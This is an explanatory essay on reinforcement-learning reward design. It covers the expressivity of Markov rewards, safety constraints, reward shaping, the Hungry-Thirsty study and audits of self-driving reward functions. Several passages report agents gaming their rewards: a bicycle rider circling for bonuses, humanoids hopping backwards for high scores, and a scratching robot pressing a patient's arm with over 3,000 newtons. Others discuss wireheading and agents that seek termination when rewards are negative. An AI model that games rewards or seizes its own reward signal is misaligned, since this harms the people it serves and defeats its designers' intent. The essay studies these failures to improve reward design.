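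In one task, the world has a left and a right state, and Bob can stay on the left forever. Alice accepts only the policy that stays on the left and would take action 1 on the right. She rejects the one that also stays on the left but would take action 2 on the right. Bob never reaches the right under either policy, so both produce the same history and earn the same return, whatever the reward. The task breaks the assumption that Alice's preferences between policies follow from her preferences between the histories they produce, but it violates none of the five axioms. If Bob had even a small chance of starting on the right, the policies would produce different lotteries, and a reward could give them different returns.

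In the other, Bob alternates between two states whatever he does, and Alice wants him to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, in either order. Let the rewards for actions 1 and 2 be *a* and *b* in the first state, and *c* and *d* in the second. Over one visit to each state, the policies earn

acceptable: *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*

unacceptable: *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*

Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. This is true even if the second state is discounted. The fifth axiom fails here, as it did with the coffee, because Bob's first action reverses Alice's preference about his second. Adding the first action to the state fixes this. Similarly, the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has no Markov reward if the state is only Bob's position. If the state also includes his last move, Alice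 can reward him for repeating it.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to construct a reward or establish that none exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. Alice's demands therefore become linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve. All acceptable policies must have the same expected return, and it must exceed, by some margin, that of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.

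They tried this on a well-known grid with a goal worth 1 and a fire worth −1, in which Bob slips sideways on 35% of his moves. The policies that Alice accepted were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, Bob had to steer at a right angle to his route and wait for a slip to carry him past. Bob learned one of these policies from the constructed reward, while the usual reward led to slightly different behaviour. They also tested small random worlds, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. That share is a poor guide to real tasks, because people don't choose tasks at random.

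A task can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that works in both, so Alice may also need to know which world Bob will be in. This cannot happen in the framework of Bowling and colleagues, where preferences over histories fix the reward before anyone specifies the world. They also object to defining a goal by the policy that achieves it, because the agent would then have nothing left to work out. Alice might answer that people care about conduct as well as results, but the framework can accommodate any conduct that shows up in a run, because a history includes the agent's actions. It excludes only preferences about what Bob would do in situations that never arise.

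### A floor under safety

Several rewards together can pick out tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for every non-degenerate set of acceptable policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. In Bob's alternating task, for example, one reward can count his uses of action 1 and another his uses of action 2. The acceptable policies are then exactly those that score at least one on both counts for each round of the two states.

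Engineers often set minimum scores like these. In a constrained goal, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above a minimum. Suppose a driverless taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping an average safety score of at least 0, and it can choose between three routes.

| Route | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −2 |
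| Ring road | 4 | 0 |
| Back streets | 0 | 2 |

This goal violates independence. The ring road is better than the shortcut because the shortcut is below the floor. Now suppose roadworks create a 50% chance that the taxi must use the back streets, whichever route it chooses. Choosing the ring road then gives average earnings of 2 and an average safety score of 1, while choosing the shortcut gives 5 and 0. Both choices now meet the floor, so the shortcut is better because it earns more. The order has reversed, as it did in Allais's choices.

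Continuity fails too. The ring road is best, the back streets come second and the shortcut is worst, so continuity requires some gamble between the ring road and the shortcut to be exactly as good as the back streets. But any chance of the shortcut, however small, pulls the average safety score below 0 and makes the gamble worse than the back streets. With no chance of the shortcut, the gamble is the ring road, which is better than the back streets. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures in a world with two steps and two actions.

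The taxi does best by tossing a coin between the shortcut and the back streets, which gives average earnings of 5 and a safety score of 0. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses the loss of both axioms to explain why the best policy for a constrained goal may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts. No Markov reward can make the coin toss the only best policy. Suppose the designer adds *w* times the safety score to the earnings. The taxi then always takes the shortcut if *w* is below 2.5 and the back streets if it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, both routes and every mixture of them are equally good.

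The designer may have reason not to want the coin toss, because it puts half the passengers on a route with a safety score of −2, which can't be seen from the average. A designer who cares about the safety of each trip has misstated the goal by setting a floor for the average.

Some learning methods make an agent randomise on purpose by adding a bonus for unpredictable choices to its reward. The bonus makes a coin toss between two equally good actions better than either action, whereas the independence axiom implies that it is exactly as good. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes this conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own randomising. Rewards and discounts still follow from the axioms much as before. Machina's example of a mother who prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to one child needs a similar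 exemption.

### Harms that nothing can offset

Dropping only the continuity axiom changes less. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who satisfies the other three axioms maximises a list of utilities instead of a single one. These lists are compared lexicographically, meaning that the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that collect rewards step by step. They assume an outcome so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. The agent then needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected reward if the agent avoids it.

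In their example, an agent can go left or right, and the larger reward is on the right. It goes left from a starting point where left is safer, and right from one where both ways are equally safe. If preferences are also memoryless and later rewards count for less, such an agent always has a policy without randomising that is best from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. These properties therefore do not depend on continuity.

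The patient who would accept no risk of death to get rid of a headache has preferences of this form. Such preferences are demanding, because the second number matters only when two policies carry exactly the same risk, which is rare. A delivery robot that put pedestrians' safety first in this way would never leave the depot if every street carried some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be less common in practice. They also note that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known environment. Suppose the safest policy is less likely than any other to cause harm by at least one chance in 1,000, and no other policy earns over 10 more in ordinary reward. Any penalty for harm above 10,000 then leads to the same choice as putting safety first. The penalty can fail if the robot later faces a choice between policies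 whose risks differ by less.

Instructions such as "never touch the fire" cause a related difficulty. A policy with any fixed chance of touching the fire at each step, however small, is practically certain to touch it during an endless run, while a policy with zero chance never does. The probability of obeying the instruction therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the chance reaches zero, whereas a discounted return changes gradually as the chance gets smaller. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for such instructions, can express these jumps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the logic can express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, even with reward machines, which add a finite memory. Markov rewards can also express some rankings that the logic cannot.

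### One number or several

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to bluff about where it has hidden them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new opening sequences. This hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal, whereas Sutton's earlier one concerns which goals a reward can express. But Silver and colleagues also maintained that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

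Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums cannot select every sensible compromise. For the taxi, the ring road scores 4 whatever weight the designer gives to safety, while the better of the other two routes always scores at least 5. No weighting selects the ring road, even though neither of the other routes beats it on both measures.

This objection applies to weighted sums, not to single numbers. A designer who thinks the ring road is best can give it a utility of 1 and the other routes 0.2 and 0.3, and the taxi will take it. On a longer trip, the utility would depend on total earnings and total safety in a way that can't be split into separate steps, so the state would have to include both totals. This is no obstacle for Silver and colleagues, who let the environment, which issues the reward, depend on the whole history. Lexicographic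 orders, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention, are a real exception because they violate continuity.

Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument, which applies even when one number expresses the goal perfectly. If the city tightens its safety rules, a taxi that has learned separate estimates of earnings and safety can work out its new best route at once, whereas one that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. Silver and colleagues preferred the single reward because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues respond that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry.

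Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. An animal in pain has to react immediately, while a hungry one can wait for hours or days, and separate bodily systems deal with the two. This is good evidence that animals track several quantities, but it doesn't show whether they combine them into one when they act. The researchers also consider a powerful agent with a single reward too dangerous to build. Separate rewards would make it easier to prioritise safety, but they wouldn't protect against a harm that the designer left out of all of them.

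### Values without a common scale

Both sides in that exchange assume that the designer can say which of two outcomes is better. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that anyone who writes a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, and they give completeness as their main example of a doubtful one. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared. Chang observes that a stick is greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

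Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds an apple and a banana equally good will take the apple if it comes with a coin, but someone who cannot decide between a career in music and one in law will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds €100 to the salary. Rewards cannot represent the second case, because two histories either have different returns, in which case one is better, or equal returns, in which case adding even the smallest bonus to one makes it better.

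Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports a discussion of this point after a talk by Abel. The psychologist Alison Gopnik brought up Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose obligations to his family and drive to paint cannot be measured on one scale. Michael DeWeese replied that brains value things as different as eating an apple and walking on the beach in a common currency, roughly dopamine. Apparent violations of the axioms might then come from the shortcuts that a limited brain has to take. A common currency would explain how Gauguin managed to choose, but it would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether one of his options was better.

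An agent has to choose, so its reward will rank the two histories whether or not the designer has a view. The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. A designer could do something similar by writing several rewards and treating one policy as better than another only if all of them rank it higher. This would reflect the designer's views more accurately, but it would leave some choices open, and the agent would need a further rule for those, such as asking a person.

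### Is a reward learner a utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. The utilitarian treats pleasure as the sign of what is good, the learner treats reward the same way, and each chooses the act it expects to produce the most pleasure or reward. Roff uses the parallel to explain some well-known failures. On this view, an agent that scores points in a way its designer never intended is doing what a maximiser should. An agent that wireheads, meaning that it takes control of its own reward signal, resembles someone who plugs into Robert Nozick's experience machine and exchanges real life for pleasant sensations. Roff adds that human utilitarians can also draw on moral feelings and education, while the agent has only its reward signal.

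Abel and Ho give reason to doubt the comparison between reward and pleasure. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They suggest that rewards are like the syntax of a language, and that their meaning is the preference relation they express. Doubling every reward leaves that relation unchanged. On this reading, a reward does not have to stand for pleasure or for anyone's welfare. A designer can reward a robot for its owner's profits or for keeping its promises. The robot would be a utilitarian only if its reward added up the welfare of everyone affected. Roff agrees that designing a reward is a moral choice.

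Even so, maximising has moral consequences of its own. Since histories include the agent's actions, a designer can penalise lying regardless of its results. But an agent that loses the same amount for every lie will tell one lie now to avoid telling two moments later. Putting honesty first in a lexicographic order does not change this, because the agent will still minimise its expected number of lies. Many critics of utilitarianism think it wrong to lie even to avoid telling more lies. A designer who agrees with them has to make lying unavailable to the agent instead of penalising it. Roff is right to the extent that reward brings in part of the structure of utilitarianism, though not its view of what is good.

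The comparison with the experience machine depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. Julia Haas observes in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* that researchers design rewards to tell an artificial agent what to achieve, but nobody does this for living organisms. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that an organism's reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that the mind tries to maximise this quantity rather than the signals. Similarly, we use signals from the retina to judge an object's distance, not to judge the signals themselves.

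Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, it updates its estimate of how good the sound is as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward + estimate for what comes next − old estimate)

If both estimates start at 0 and the cheese gives a reward of 1, the sound's value rises to 1. In practice, learning programs make only part of this change at each update. On the usual view, the mouse both learns from the reward and seeks it. de Font-Reaulx separates these roles. On this account, someone who stimulates their own reward signal produces misleading evidence. A rational agent that knows where the signal came from will disregard it, as we disregard an optical illusion, so it has no reason to wirehead. Roff's prediction applies to an agent whose goal is the signal itself. de Font-Reaulx treats ordinary reinforcement learning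 as the special case in which the agent has that goal.

However, an agent can disregard a false signal only if it knows something about how its signals relate to value. Temporal-difference learning still reaches the right estimates if the signal is correct on average for each step, but it fails if the signal is systematically wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If this agent learns only from the signal, further meals will make it more confident that sweets are good for it.

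## The Hungry-Thirsty experiment: scoring single steps instead of whole runs

A designer who knows that a sum of rewards can express a goal still has to choose the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people do this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. It adapted the grid world from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which argued that the reward an agent learns from need not be the measure its designer uses to judge it.

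The grid has food in one corner, water in another, and walls between some of the squares. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A run lasts 200 steps and is scored by the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to drink when thirsty, then walk to the food and eat until thirsty again.

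This measure is already a Markov reward, since the agent can receive 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for the others. All the learning algorithms in the study could learn from it, so nobody needed to invent another reward.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were mostly master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They thought aloud as they worked and had to train at least three agents. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten on the true measure. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so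 the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

Almost all of them (97%) departed from the simple reward, and on average they tried four different sets of numbers. Trial and error seems to be normal practice. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it to design their latest reward.

To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each one and compared its true score with the best possible score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible. The experts were supposed to write a reward that worked for every layout, so the 53% that failed specified the wrong task.

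The recordings suggest why. Most experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger.

| State | True measure | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
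| Neither | 1 | 1 |

As verdicts on single moments, these numbers are understandable, since the agent has to deal with its thirst before it can eat. But the agent adds them up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and that an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty. Standing at the water then earns 0.3 a step. A trip on which thirst holds off until the agent reaches the food earns, on average:

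- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for the nine steps out
- 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 for ten steps of eating, on the last of which thirst returns
- 9 × (−1) = −9 for the nine steps back, hungry and thirsty
- 0.3 for the drink at the end

The total is 2.65 in 29 steps, while staying at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7. Most trips go worse than this, because 61% of the time the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back.

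| Policy | Steps without hunger, out of 200 | P25's reward over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the water and drink | 0 | 60 |
| Fetch water, then eat | about 45 | about −17 |

P25's agent should therefore drink for the whole run and never eat. With the food three steps away, the trips would earn about 0.32 a step by the same arithmetic, slightly more than drinking. The study's software picked a new layout each time someone trained an agent, so an expert who got an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

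Only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, P23, pointed out that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward function gave that state a reward of 0.5 and failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

P25 needed to change the gaps between the four rewards, because each step of the walk back earns 1.3 less than standing at the water, while each step of eating earns only 0.7 more. The problem isn't that 0.3 and 0.5 are positive. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 1 from all four rewards would lower every policy's return by 200 without changing which policy is best.

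### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A reward can specify the right task but still work poorly for learning. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it outperforms an alternative with the algorithm and settings being used but does worse than that alternative across algorithms and settings in general. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true scores the agents achieved. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, reordered the ranking almost completely. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.11, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the discount factor had a similar effect, which is less surprising because the discount is part of what the agent maximises.

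Twenty-two experts had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least for the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had earlier tried a function that clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose, since a final choice could be best with two of the algorithms and still fail. The margin was also small, equivalent to four extra steps without hunger per training run.

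Some of the differences were very large, though. P20 tried the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table above, and a standard algorithm achieved about 28 steps without hunger per training run. P20 then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, and the same algorithm achieved 0.2. If runs are of equal length, subtracting 5 from each of the new numbers and dividing by 100 doesn't change the order of any two policies. This gives −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.95, which is nearly the first set. The size of the numbers is therefore the most likely cause. The unit of reward is arbitrary in theory, but learning algorithms can be very sensitive to it, which is also why DeepMind's engineers clipped Atari scores.

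Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and another as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first would at least remain available as the true measure for judging the result.

### Why the zero of reward matters

Adding a constant to all rewards is harmless in Hungry-Thirsty only because every run has the same length. Suppose instead that the agent gets −1 for each step and a run ends when it reaches a goal ten steps away, but it could also wander for 100 steps.

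| Behaviour | −1 per step | After adding 2 to every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | −10 | 10 |
| Wander for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

The delivery robot's long route overtook the short one in the same way. A utility applies to a whole outcome, so adding a constant *c* to every utility raises each option's expected utility by *c*, because the probabilities of its outcomes add up to 1. A reward applies to a single step, so adding *c* to every reward raises a policy's expected return by *c* times the expected number of steps. This favours policies that keep the run going if *c* is positive and policies that end it if *c* is negative.

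In runs that never end, the constant is harmless again because, with a discount factor γ, it adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. For *c* = 2 and γ = 0.99, that is 200.

We can also treat a run that ends as one that continues forever in a final state with a reward of 0. The constant caused the problem above because we added it to every state except that final one. If the agent also gets 2 for each step it spends at the goal, then over 100 steps going straight there earns 10 + 90 × 2 = 190 and wandering earns 100. The gap is 90, the same as before we added the constant.

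### When death counts as zero

An agent that can be destroyed is in the same position as one whose run can end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation by weighing all the programs that might be generating its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for a reward maximiser, dying is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 and never leaving it.

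Death gives the agent a return of 0 even if nobody writes that into the reward function, and this affects what the agent does. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action has a positive expected return. If its rewards are all negative, it seeks death, because 0 is the highest return it can get. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to make an agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

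*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the run ends before the agent gets anything. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

always action 1: 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

always action 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

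The safe action is better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 a step and action 2 gives −1. Their values become −2 and −1/3, so the dangerous action is now better.

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that a designer can assign a utility to any history, including one that breaks off. The designer then chooses explicitly how bad it is to be cut short, instead of leaving this to depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the missing probability has to mean death. It might only mean that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and a cautious agent could then assume the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, and both readings give the same value. But in the example the lowest reward is 1, so the cautious agent assumes it will get at least 1 at every later step.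 This raises the value of action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice. An agent's attitude to danger can therefore depend on whether it treats the end of its observations as the end of its rewards.

### Hints that leave the best policy alone

An agent rewarded only when it succeeds may take very long to succeed by accident, so designers often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this on an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

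Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. The rider gets −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. From 20 steps away, riding straight to the goal earns −20 + 60 + 100 = 140 and ends the run. If half the steps of a circle count as being in the right direction, circling earns an average of 0.5 a step, so the total reaches 200 after 400 steps and keeps growing.

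The bonus rewards the rider for approaching the goal but charges nothing for moving away again. Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it:

hint for moving from *s* to *s′* = γ × Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

For the bicycle, the potential could be −3 times the number of steps to the goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal still earns 3, but a step away now earns −3, so the hints for a full circle add up to zero. The hints on every route to the goal add up to 60, however long the route is.

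The same cancellation happens with discounting. When we add up the hints over a run of *T* steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

γ^*T* × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first term disappears if the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, or if the final state has a potential of 0. The second term does not depend on what the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make a bad policy the best one in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies in a given task.

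Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. If every state has a potential of −200 and γ = 0.99, each step adds −198 + 200 = 2 to the reward. If the run can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the last step adds 200 instead of 2, which makes up for all the 2s the agent gives up by finishing.

A potential would also have let P25 express that thirst matters. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, with no discounting. Quenching thirst then adds 1 to the reward, becoming thirsty again subtracts 1, and standing at the water adds nothing. P25 could not have expressed this with the study's four numbers, because the hint depends on the change from one state to the next.

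*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared safe, potential-based hints with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the robot learned only marginally faster with the safe hints. But their size affected the results much less, which would spare the designer some trial and error.

### Ranking whole runs

Shaping helps only a designer who already has a correct reward to add hints to. For designers who are still looking for one, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose asking someone who knows the task to rank whole runs, or lotteries over runs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces the ranking:

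coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*) × (*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and *Y* the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a car that drives safely has a return of 10, one that stays parked has 0 and one that crashes has −50. A 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

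The return for a crash would have to be below −90 to rank that pair correctly. Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1 for any three returns in the correct order, and nobody would notice the problem. The standard gamble works for the same reason, since ranking certain outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are. Ranking whole runs does reveal something about the rewards for single steps, because different runs mix the steps in different proportions. If someone ranks a run with 45 steps of eating above one spent entirely at the water, that ranking alone conflicts with P25's numbers.

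Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on Hungry-Thirsty with 11 practitioners. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs that was presented as an expert's but was generated from the true measure. They then chose between pairs of reward functions, which included functions Booth and colleagues had collected, as well as rescaled or shifted versions of those functions. Each participant did this under three conditions.

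| Information given | Better reward function chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When participants had only the reward functions, more than half did no better than chance. Participants also took about twice as long on average as with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

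Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 15 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to these landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were small and results varied widely within each.

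Choosing weights was still laborious with the coefficient, as participants adjusted them 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The team therefore also trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In three standard simulations, agents trained on these reward functions did at least as well as those trained on rewards learned by the usual method.

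In both studies, the rankings covered only single runs, not gambles. Participants could therefore use the coefficient to help weigh eating against drinking, or a smooth landing against a quick one, but not to check how their rewards handled risk.

### Automated trial and error

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. A model writes a reward function as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports that such rewards typically far surpass those written by people. The study compared six of these methods on the same tasks with the same amount of training, and tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback or showing it its last four attempts. Adding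 a few simple choices to an existing method was enough to outperform all six.

These methods search much more widely than P25 could in an hour, but they still need a measure of success. Hungry-Thirsty has one that nobody disputes. Simulated robots usually come with a score that somebody else designed, and two of the researchers watched recordings of 67 trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. The tasks required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl. Nine agents achieved more than 75% of the maximum score, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

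Two raters from the research team are a small panel, and a strange gait may not matter if the robot reaches its destination. A more serious problem appeared in a simulation of a robot scratching a patient's itch. One agent scored well on the task's official reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

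## Reward functions for self-driving cars: how bad a crash must be

In the example that Muslimani and colleagues used, a car has a return of 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, and a 10% risk of a crash is not enough to keep it parked. Continuity, one of the four axioms behind the standard gamble, lets us work out what risk would be enough. Some gamble between arriving and crashing must be exactly as good as staying parked. If *q* is the probability of a crash in that gamble, then

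0 = (1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−50), so *q* = 10/60 = 1/6

A car that maximises this return will set off whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. For any three returns, the highest acceptable risk is

*q* = (arrive − parked) / (arrive − crash)

This is the standard gamble run backwards, because the designer has already chosen the numbers and can use them to find the indifference point.

Suppose arriving earns a reward of 10, staying parked earns 0, and the designer wants the car to stay parked whenever the risk of a crash is above one in a million. The penalty for a crash must then be 10 × 999,999, or about 10 million. That is much closer than a penalty of 50 to what most people would want from a car, even though 50 may look severe and 10 million absurd next to a reward of 10.

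### An audit of published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten had fully described its learning problem, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could calculate returns for all but one of the ten, in which a collision appeared to be impossible.

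They began with a comparison that involves no probabilities. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. In seven of the nine cases, the car that crashed had the higher return, so an agent maximising that return would choose a drive that was certain to end in the crash over staying parked.

One of the seven reward functions came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and takes off 0.00002 points for a collision that completely wrecks the car, so 0.02 millimetres of progress makes up for the wreck. Another, from a 2019 study of driving through a roundabout, takes off 10 points for a collision but gives about 5 for every tenth of a second at a good speed, so about two tenths of a second at that speed makes up for the collision.

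Rewarding each metre also treats half a journey as half as good as a whole one. Knox and colleagues say that, for their own commutes, they would prefer a taxi service that cancels half its trips to one that always drops them off halfway.

Two reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked. One was for crossing junctions where other vehicles block the view, and the other was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving slowly through crowds.

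| Reward function | Arrive | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Highest acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | any |
| Roundabout (2019) | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 | any |
| Junction (2018) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 3.8% |

(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the return for a crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their other results follow from −2,342.)

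LeTS-Drive has by far the largest crash penalty, but even a successful trip has a negative return because every moment is penalised. Driving is worthwhile only because staying parked has an even lower return, which is −120 if the time limit is two minutes. With a four-minute limit, it would be −240, and the highest acceptable crash risk would rise from 3.8% to 9%. The time limit, which the designers may have chosen for convenience, therefore helps determine how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable.

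### Kilometres per collision

Knox and colleagues converted these risks into distances so that they could compare them with human driving. If the highest acceptable crash risk is *q*, the car makes (1 − *q*)/*q* successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip. So

distance per collision = ((1 − *q*)/*q* + 0.5) × length of a trip

A collision risk of one in six per trip means five completed trips and one half-completed trip for each collision. If each trip is 1 km long, that is 5.5 km per collision. The junction is about 20 metres across, so its 16.5% risk gives 0.11 km per collision. LeTS-Drive's trips are about 40 metres long, which gives 1.02 km per collision.

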